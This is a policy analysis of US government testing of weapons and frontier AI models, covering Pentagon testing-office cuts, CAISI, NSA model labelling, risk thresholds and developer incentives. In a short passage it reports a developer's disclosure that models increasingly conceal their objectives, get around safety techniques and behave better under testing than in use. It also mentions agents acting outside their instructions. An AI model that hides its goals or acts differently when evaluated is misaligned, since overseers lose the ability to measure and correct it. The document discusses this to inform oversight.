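Other incentives make overseers too lenient. The testing office depends on the services and their contractors for most of its data, and it now plans to use more results from companies' own tests. This could save months of repeated work, but if a company avoids a test that might embarrass it, the office may lack the evidence that test would have produced.

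The Secretary largely controls the staff and budget request of the Pentagon's testing office, which judges the Secretary's own programs. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, opened the annual report by describing how the office supports Secretary Hegseth's acquisition strategy, which has a section called "Reduce Test Oversight". An acting director could hardly have attacked the strategy, but the report still states plainly that some weapons do not work.

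GAO is in a stronger position because it works for Congress and the Pentagon does not set its budget. But it needs the Pentagon's documents and cannot freely publish what the department restricts. According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which summarises an article in Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon blocked publication of a GAO report on the F-35 by labelling it controlled unclassified information. That label covers material that is not secret but that the government does not release.

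The inspector general works inside the department and often issues warnings late. The office's warning about the JLTV came almost three years after the Army signed the production contract. Congressional committees have the most power, but a member whose constituents build a weapon has a reason to overlook its faults. Members of the minority party can do little more than ask questions. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth 26 questions about the testing office.

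### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the testing office to drop any work the law did not require and to shrink its civilian staff. Congress asked GAO to review the results. Between January and June 2026, GAO's auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order, read documents from the office and its main contractor, and interviewed officials. Their table of authorised civilian positions shows that the office recovered unevenly.

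| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Several accounts give a higher starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 126 positions, of which 106 were filled, but the units in GAO's table add up to 89. By January 2026 the cyber unit had regained nearly all its positions, while the unit that oversees land vehicles had about a quarter of its original positions.

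The number of programs under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to watch them. Even with the shorter list, there were about 3.8 programs for each civilian position in January 2026, up from about three before the cuts.

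In July 2025, for example, the office removed the Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector, a portable alarm for chemical weapons, from the list, explaining that development had stabilised. But engineers had changed the software to reduce false alarms and added a part to prevent overheating, and the office wrote that the program had not finished the retests needed for an accurate evaluation. The decision on full-rate production was due in March 2026.

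The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times (2026) reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had dealt with the services at a rank roughly equal to a two-star general's. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the test data, so a stoppage on a support contract cut off access to it for about two months.

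GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon in which this had happened. Some of its evidence also comes from employees with an interest in increasing staff, though the staffing figures and the shorter list do not depend on their opinions.

Oversight of fast-track programs is especially thin. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to watch more of them, yet by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. If the office caught every fault in those 15 and companies couldn't predict which programs it would choose, the average chance of detection would be 14%, below the 22% needed in the radar example. In practice, the people running a program know whether they have to send the office a test plan, so its oversight gives them a strong reason to look for faults in the 15 programs but no reason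 in the remaining roughly 95. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests.

### The department's case

Hegseth based the cuts on an internal review, which he said had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. The services have their own testers, so a central office that repeats their work could waste time and money. A smaller staff could also concentrate on the programs that matter most.

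The department has offered little evidence that this describes the office it cut. By May 2026 it had not shown GAO any analysis justifying the reorganisation, according to Warren's office. It had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected testing. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

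The projected savings are also small compared with the cost of one serious failure. When the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle missed its reliability goal, the extra development cost $750 million, equal to two and a half years of the projected savings. But the testing office was fully staffed at the time and did not prevent that failure, so the $750 million is not an estimate of what the office would have saved.

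In summer 2026, the Pentagon also removed the office's annual reports from public view, including ones that had been online for years. Readers now need a department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for future reports but hardly applies to old ones, which any adversary could already have copied. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put its own copies online (POGO (2026)).

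The law requires each report to have an unclassified version that anyone may distribute. Without that version, a company whose product fails a test faces less embarrassment, and members of Congress outside the defence committees have less information when they vote on the product's funding.

### Does testing cause delay?

Testing can delay a program because the trials take time or because they reveal a fault that takes time to repair. Cutting tests saves the trial time but not the repair time, unless the fault never turns out to matter. Repairs usually cost more once production has begun.

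Faults in the JLTV's design and in the communications satellite's fasteners caused the delays described earlier. But a few cases with known faults cannot show how much of the delay across all programs comes from testing.

The testing office's 2025 results show that trials still find serious faults. The office had enough evidence to judge whether 11 systems could do their jobs, and found four (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. It rated three of 13 systems (23%) suitable, down from 48%, and six of 12 (50%) survivable, or able to withstand attack, up from 30%. With so few systems, a handful of unusual programs could explain any of these changes.

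Common problems included immature software and poor reliability, which soldiers would encounter whether or not anyone had tested for them. In ten of its 28 reports on individual systems, the office could not fully judge one or more qualities because early testing and early fielding had produced too little data. Getting equipment to troops sooner can therefore mean fielding it before anyone knows whether it works.

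The department is right that testing could be quicker. The office reports a shortage of airspace for long-range weapons, too few aircraft that can imitate a modern enemy's, and instrument ships near the end of their lives. It also wants to merge tests that contractors, developers and operational testers now run separately. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers earlier. By August 2026 the Pentagon had not carried out any of that report's 13 recommendations, according to Warren's office. These changes could shorten testing without weakening oversight, whereas removing overseers would not fix the shortages.

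The office rated 62% of the testing it reviewed in 2025 as adequate, about the same as in earlier years. The cuts came only four months before the fiscal year ended, so this figure is weak evidence about their effect.

### What the testing office says about AI

In its latest annual report, the office says it lacks expertise in AI. It needs people skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure how well AI systems perform and how risky they are. It also wants simulated ranges for autonomous systems, and cyber testers who understand attacks that use AI. Its staff completed a study for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. But the reorganisation closed a directorate whose duties included emerging technology.

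The office also recommends scientific surveys of the people who operate AI-heavy systems, covering workload, fatigue and frustration. Such surveys would help with a frontier model, since a tired analyst may stop checking its answers, but they cannot reveal errors that the analyst never noticed.

The annual report has separate entries for ten department-wide programs, including the F-35, but none of them is a frontier model. The closest comparison is the entry on commercial office software and other shared computing services. Many of these projects have no test strategy and no program organisation to track their cost and performance. The office warns that deploying them untested endangers operations, particularly under cyberattack. A model that reaches a million users through GenAI.mil could create the same problem.

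### CAISI and its agreements

The Commerce Department has done most government testing of frontier models. Its testing office, CAISI, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never used.

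Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure what the model could do if someone got past its refusals, for example whether it could help plan a cyberattack. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests on classified networks. In March 2026, CAISI also agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform on which civilian agencies try out models.

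CAISI has no product to deliver, so it lacks a program manager's reason to approve one early. But it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies it evaluates, and a developer that disliked its results could decline to renew. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that no statute gives CAISI permanent standing either. Collin Burns, who had given up shares in Anthropic to become CAISI's new director, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his past work at the company.

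CAISI can tell a developer about a problem but cannot block a release. Publishing its findings is one of the few ways it can make a bad evaluation costly for the developer, because customers can read the results and buy elsewhere. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the new executive order into effect.

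*CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) defended the centre's public work, including its comparisons of Chinese and American models. Testing continued during the pause, and developers could still fix the problems CAISI found. But they would lose fewer sales over a poor result if customers never heard of it.

### The NSA's classified label

Under the executive order of 2 June, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", a label that concerns their cyber abilities. CAISI's parent body, the Commerce Department's standards institute, only helps to develop the classified test. Tillipman proposes an open standard, with CAISI in charge and the NSA supplying only secret information about threats.

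The case for having the NSA test models is that it knows more than any civilian office about how foreign hackers work. A public test of hacking ability could also help the people it is meant to stop. But the NSA has used a frontier model itself, so it may value the same abilities it must judge as dangers.

The NSA director also leads both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in research centres that the government already funds, which do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. One of the centres it suggests is part of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Hegseth ended the institute's support to the Pentagon testing office in 2025.

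Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

### After the August deadline

The White House said it had finished the voluntary review framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

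*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had already seen the framework, while the White House had largely left out companies that release open models. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. A company that knows what reviewers will ask can prepare for it, so the unequal access gives large suppliers an advantage in competing for government work.

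On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light approach, which Trump called "self-policing". The accord does not create a government auditor or a common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A contracting officer who receives audits from two of the companies may be unable to compare them.

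Trump also told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

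The centre still publishes some guidance. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent departs from its instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the guidance defines both an incident, in which an agent's uninstructed actions break the operator's controls, and a near miss. An agency could copy those definitions into a contract, which would help it learn about failures after they begin but would not help it choose a model.

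### How much risk is acceptable?

Even a well-funded evaluator needs a standard for how safe a model must be. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), researchers at the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the government lets AI companies set this standard themselves, and so accepts more risk from commercial models than from other defence systems.

Their argument begins with nuclear power. Engineers can estimate how likely an accident is, but in a democracy public institutions should decide how much risk people have to accept. Chauncey Starr, who helped found risk analysis, proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to one a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers then have to show that a particular plant stays within the limit. Military safety standards similarly set limits for a particular system in a particular use.

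Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have replaced this method with tests of general ability and with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Neither kind of test shows that a model is safe enough for a given job. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, but a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence that it can tell an ambulance from a missile launcher. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that talk of a race with China makes the lower standard seem patriotic, and that terms such as "safety case" can mislead officials into thinking a model has met military standards.

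Engineers often express such limits as safety integrity levels, which set how often a protective system may fail when needed. The table gives the highest failure rate permitted at each level. The last column gives the number of trials in a row a system must pass to give 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher. For a permitted rate p, that number is the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

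| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Firing 29,956 missiles would be too expensive, but an automated test can ask a model that many questions. It is harder to write questions that resemble real missions and to know the right answers. The calculation also assumes that each trial is independent, so thousands of slightly reworded questions would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Testing would also have to start again for a new version of the model.

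Hegseth's reply for the Pentagon is that delay also kills people, so a strict limit on a tool's errors may not keep troops safe. Under Khlaaf and Myers West's method, he would at least have to state how many errors he would accept.

One can also defend a lower standard by comparing the model with people. Suppose analysts misidentify 2% of vehicles and a model misidentifies 1%. Rejecting the model because it falls short of level 3 would leave the military with twice as many mistakes. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The difference matters, since a thousand copies of a model can all make the same mistake on the same day. That is a reason to measure which errors a model makes as well as how many, but it doesn't justify ignoring the comparison with people.

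The testing office's results for 2025 show that defence systems also fall short of their standards in practice. Commercial AI may therefore get easier treatment than weapons on paper, with a smaller difference in what troops actually receive.

Tests of general ability are still useful, because a trial of how well a model recognises vehicles would never reveal that it can break into a computer network. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West called many worries about such abilities speculative, but the Associated Press reported that by November 2026 AI companies had disclosed their models' involvement in real cyberattacks. Evaluators such as CAISI are right to look for dangerous abilities, whatever the buyer wants the model for.

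A commander could not learn from CAISI's evaluations or the NSA's label how often a model confuses an ambulance with a missile launcher. The Pentagon testing office has the right experience to find out, but it has fewer staff than before and no legal duty to examine most agreements with AI developers. Unless someone adds the model to the testing office's list, the program office has to decide which errors matter, how many it will accept and who will run the test.

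## Do AI developers have better reasons to test than defence contractors?

If no government office tests a model for the job it will do, troops depend on whatever tests the developer chose to run. That matters less if developers have strong reasons of their own to look for faults. The case for buying fast depends on developers having such reasons, since a 30-day target for new models leaves little time for anyone else to test. People who want to make safety evidence a condition of sale doubt that those reasons are strong enough for military work.

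The table compares typical sellers of each kind. Integrators are in the middle because they sell to the government but depend on a developer for the model.

| | Defence contractor | Integrator | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for development | Largely the government | The integrator or the government for the software, the developer for the model | Investors and commercial customers |
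| Customers | One main buyer | Government agencies, often companies too | Thousands of companies and many millions of people |
| Cost of a public failure | Repairs, occasionally a cancelled program | Perhaps the contract, though it can change models | Lost sales in every market |
| Time to the next version | Years | Months, depending on the developer | Months |
| Who holds the test results | The contractor and the government | The integrator for the whole system, the developer for the model | The developer |
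| What staff and investors want | Production orders | More government orders | Fast growth and, at some companies, safety |
| Can it stop selling to the government? | Hardly | Rarely | Usually, at a small direct cost |

### Customers as testers

A defence contractor depends on one buyer, while a developer must recover the cost of a model from many customers who can leave. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. About 250 of them brought in at least $10 million.

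With that many customers, a fault they all share seldom stays hidden for long. Suppose each of the 11,900 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing and reporting a particular fault in a given quarter. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.9999¹¹⁹⁰⁰, or about 70%. That is above the 61% at which testing became the cheaper choice in the radar example. If the only customers were 100 government offices, the chance would be about 1%.

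This protects the Pentagon only against faults that commercial customers can encounter. A bank will notice if a model writes bad code, but it will never use the model to tell an ambulance from a missile launcher. If an error appears only in military work, the military is the only customer that can find it, and the developer has little more reason to look for it than a defence contractor has.

A model is much easier to repair than a truck, so an AI developer has more reason than a truck manufacturer to look for faults, because it can fix them. But easy repairs also make it tempting to release a model early and let customers find the faults.

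Integrators can switch models as well as repair them. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single vendor of language models, according to Fortune (2026). A company that can switch vendors has good reason to compare models before choosing one, but less reason to study any one of them in depth. It can test the finished product on the government's data, which the developer may never see. But it usually can't see the developer's test records, so if the model fails, it may not be able to find out why.

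### What a $200 million agreement is worth

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.96 billion. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that all the company's contracts with government agencies together bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue.

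The share was much larger when Anthropic signed. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. This implies an average of about $850 million a quarter in 2025, and $25 million would have been 3% of that. The bargaining power that this agreement gave the Pentagon over the company therefore fell by a factor of about 20 in little more than a year.

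Money can matter to a decision even when it is a small share of revenue. The $5 million a quarter at stake in the hypothetical subscription is only 0.03% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, but it is more than the $1 million the extra testing would cost.

Because government work is a small share of its revenue, a developer can also refuse terms. A shipyard that builds submarines has almost nobody else to sell them to, while Anthropic could turn down the Department of War's terms and keep nearly all its direct revenue. The department could leave too. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June 2026, less than four months after the break, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on one provider. A buyer that can switch this quickly can more credibly threaten to punish a bad test result than a buyer waiting for a half-built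 ship can.

### Why the ratio misleads

Exclusion by one agency can spread to customers who had no part in the dispute. On the day of Hegseth's announcement, GSA removed Anthropic from its schedule and from USAi, and ended its price agreement with the company. Within days, the Treasury announced that it would stop using Claude, and the State Department switched its chatbot to OpenAI. PPC Land reports that Judge Lin found that three deals were cancelled and other potential partners delayed talks.

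In March, insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting exclusion would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. Anthropic gives no such figure in its prospectus for investors. It does warn them that the dispute could lead customers to delay buying, not buy at all or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

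So far, the dispute has done little visible damage to Anthropic's sales. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, while the Pentagon still excluded Claude. The dispute also helped drive a spike in use that briefly took Claude to the top of Apple's US app rankings, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). But a court had suspended some of the government's measures by then, so these figures do not show what full enforcement would have cost.

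The government imposed these losses because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because a model failed a safety test. Other developers have therefore learned that it can be expensive to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but much less about what they would lose by selling it a faulty model.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, and the department later lifted the restrictions. A developer that expects such an order after a dangerous failure has far more to lose than a Pentagon contract. But that gives it a stronger reason to test only if it thinks officials would respond to evidence about safety rather than to their opinion of the company.

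The ratio is very different for SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. The US government supplied 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, down from 24.2% and 25.2% in the two years before, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). That is $3.9 billion of about $18.7 billion in total revenue. The total includes xAI and the social network X, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), so the share would probably be higher without them.

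xAI's own $200 million agreement is worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. But a quarrel over Grok could put the rest of the $3.9 billion at risk, including rocket launches and military satellites. SpaceX also needs the money from its other businesses to support its AI work, which had an operating loss of $6.35 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials*. The government depends on SpaceX in turn, since the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches that year.

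SpaceX is both a defence contractor and an AI developer. It depends on the government, so it has a strong reason to supply whatever officials ask for. It would probably respond more readily than Anthropic if the Pentagon made payment depend on safety tests, but it would also have more reason to provide quick delivery and few refusals if the Pentagon mainly wanted those.

### What a reputation for safety is worth

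AI developers sell to companies that have a lot to lose from an unreliable model. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win large businesses as customers. For a developer like this, testing is partly advertising. A defence contractor gains much less from a good reputation, because its buyer has few other suppliers and often has to return to one that disappointed it.

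The main developers have also published policies on when they will test their models for dangerous abilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares three of these policies, which tie testing to effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. OpenAI promised new evaluations each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Under these policies, if effective compute grew 16-fold, OpenAI would have to run four rounds of evaluation, Anthropic two and Google DeepMind one.

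Employees, journalists and customers can compare a company's published promises with what it does. But the companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them, and the ones that Hastings-Woodhouse examined left important gaps. Anthropic had not yet said which abilities would put a model in its next risk category, although it expected its models to reach that category within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores at which it would act.

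Anthropic has a further reason to keep its promises because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests this corporate status could lead some investors to value the shares less. The status gives managers some legal protection if they delay a release, but it does not specify how much testing is enough.

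Some people who work at AI developers also worry about their own product in a way that few engineers at a truck factory do. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that there is concern inside the company about catastrophic or existential risks, and Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Staff with such fears will look for dangerous behaviour even when their employer gains nothing from it. They will naturally focus more on whether a model could help with an attack or escape human control than on whether it misreads one satellite photograph in a hundred.

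### The price of another month

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays most of the cost of a defence contractor's delays. An AI developer bears the full cost of its own, so a month of extra testing can cost it far more than it would cost the contractor.

Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, or about $565 million a month at the level of the third quarter of 2026. Suppose also that one more month of testing would cut the chance of a serious public failure from 3% to 1%. The delay would then pay for itself only if a failure would cost the company more than about $28 billion, or five months' revenue. If the same tests took one week, the break-even cost would fall to about $6.6 billion. These estimates leave out the cost of serving the extra customers, which would make waiting somewhat cheaper. They also leave out competition, which makes waiting more expensive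 because customers who move to a rival's new model during the delay may not come back.

This pressure is strongest on companies that lose money. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that the slower growth worried investors and that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war with Chinese competitors. A company about to sell shares has an extra reason to avoid a scandal, but its investors can see slow growth in each quarter's results, while they may never learn that a longer test prevented a failure.

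Developers also evaluate their own models, and they increasingly use those models to do it. Anthropic told investors that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It added that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Somebody at the Tacoma foundry had to falsify the steel tests, but an AI developer could report a wrong result in good faith because the model behaved better during the test than it would in use.

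The worst failures would also cost more than any company could pay. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of harm, its owners could lose at most a fifth of that amount. A company that cared only about its owners' money would therefore test too little for such an event, even if it tested carefully for ordinary faults. Defence contractors have the same problem with rare and deadly faults, though the harm from one truck or radar is usually much smaller.

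A developer thus has much stronger reasons than a defence contractor to remove the faults that its customers notice. For faults that cause rare disasters or matter only in military use, its commercial incentives are not clearly better than a contractor's, and it loses more from each day of delay. Whether it tests for these faults depends largely on what the government asks and pays it to do.

### What the released contracts pay for

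The Pentagon released more than 400 pages of its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI after the news site The Intercept sued for them. Officials had blacked out large parts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, describes the July 2025 agreements and some later amendments.

The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and the Pentagon also wanted their advice. Under all four agreements, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario. In return, they may receive briefings on military missions and threats, and test datasets for the Pentagon's uses.

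The test data could help developers find faults that commercial customers never encounter. With a set of military images, a developer can measure how often its model confuses an ambulance with a missile launcher. The government would still need to withhold other questions for its own tests.

The agreements also pay the companies for "risk forecasting", which means predicting the dangers their next models might bring. The stated reason is that frontier developers see clearly what is coming and can help the Pentagon avoid surprises, and they probably do know more than anyone else. However, a developer makes its own next model harder to sell if it predicts a serious fault in it, and gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more if it predicts danger from a foreign rival's model.

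Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the forecasts developers have offered so far contain little evidence and emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She considers it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products and would rely on independent assessment instead. Her objection is strong if the forecasts replace a government test, but weaker if officials use them to decide what to test, since even a biased forecast can include a danger that nobody in the Pentagon had considered.

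An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 lets the company's engineers work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. These engineers could see faults that never appear in a laboratory. Officials blacked out the amendment's whole section on "System Oversight". The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the Pentagon had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

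The most disputed wording concerns what OpenAI was to test. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract, P00003, that lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables and defines them as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

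An OpenAI spokesman said the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that the company had rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

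The released papers do not show which account is right. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading on testing mission models, but officials blacked out the text beneath it, and neither side has produced the full final contract. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but its report is based on government documents and it published the company's denial. Even if OpenAI is right, the wording shows what the Pentagon asked for.

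A request for few refusals affects what a developer tests. Anyone can count how often a model refuses, so a buyer can easily enforce such a term. A developer under that term has a reason to find and remove every unnecessary refusal, which helps an analyst who needs an answer about explosives. It has no similar reason to find out how often the model answers confidently and wrongly. The wording that The Intercept published does not tie payment to any safety result, although the redacted parts may.

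### What sellers disclose when asked

Buyers who cannot test a model often ask the seller to fill in a form. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied how well this works for American local governments. They examined the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies. The questions cover how a system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs.

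The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 3 with a published transparency rubric. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 received full marks. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data, often for answers that could describe almost any system. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data with proprietary methods.

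Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Some of the other vendors reported a figure without describing the test, for example 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None used a public test dataset, so a city could not compare two products even when both had a score.

The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable register, and vendors saw them partly as a way to attract customers. Vendors also feared that competitors could use freedom of information requests to obtain anything a vendor told a public agency. Both motives encourage vendors to describe benefits at length and say little about weaknesses.

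Vendors that had built their product on another company's model often could not answer because they had no access to the developer's training data or to details of how the model worked. This supports having the government obtain evidence directly from the developer.

The study is weaker evidence about the largest developers. All the vendors interviewed had 200 employees or fewer and sold products such as chatbots for residents and tools for evaluating proposals. A frontier developer has more staff to run tests and publishes more about its models. The FactSheets were also voluntary and mostly public, whereas the Pentagon can demand confidential answers and punish false ones. Companies would then have less to fear from competitors, but they would still prefer to leave out a bad result if the question allowed it.

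Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation and adding audits, pilots or tests before relying on the answers. One official said that a vendor had answered openly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers to catch it out. If a buyer ties money to disclosure, a seller that expects to lose $5 million for an honest answer will be less open. The buyer can partly avoid this by withholding payment only on the basis of its own test results and promising not to penalise the seller for faults that it reports early and repairs.

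### If the government ran the project

The government could also pay companies to develop a model under its direction instead of buying finished ones. In a workshop described in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated how likely this was. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a US-led project would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that an American project built the first one by 2035. They were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

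The workshop's definition of a government-led project required the government to decide when to start and stop training and to acquire the finished model. The forecasters and experts thought a consortium of laboratories was the most likely form, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9% and a government laboratory at 4%. So in about two-thirds of the cases they imagined, the government would direct private companies, much as it does when it orders a new aircraft.

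A government-run project would make careful testing easier in three ways. Milestones would regain the power they lose when a developer has already paid for its model, because officials could refuse to fund the next training run until they had seen the test results. The contract could also give officials all the data. And the companies would no longer lose $565 million for each month of delay, since the government would be paying.

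It would also remove the customers who find faults and the commercial reputation that makes faults expensive. If 100 government offices used the model and no company did, the chance of discovering the fault in the earlier example would fall from 70% to 1%. Secrecy would make public embarrassment less likely. The companies would go back to earning money as defence contractors do, by keeping the program funded until the next award, and a bad test result would threaten that award.

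Several pressures would remain after the change. Engineers at the companies would still know more about the model than the officials supervising them. Program managers would still move on after a few years and want to show progress before they left. Competition between companies might fade, but the workshop's participants named China's military and technological threat as a leading reason for starting such a project. Officials who had started it for that reason would find it hard to pause.

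Whether the project used a single contractor or a consortium would affect how easily officials could act on a bad test result. A single contractor would soon be almost impossible to replace, like the builder of a half-finished warship. In a consortium, the government could pay one laboratory to look for faults in another's model. The laboratories might go easy on each other if they expected to swap roles later, so the government would have to pay them according to the faults they found.

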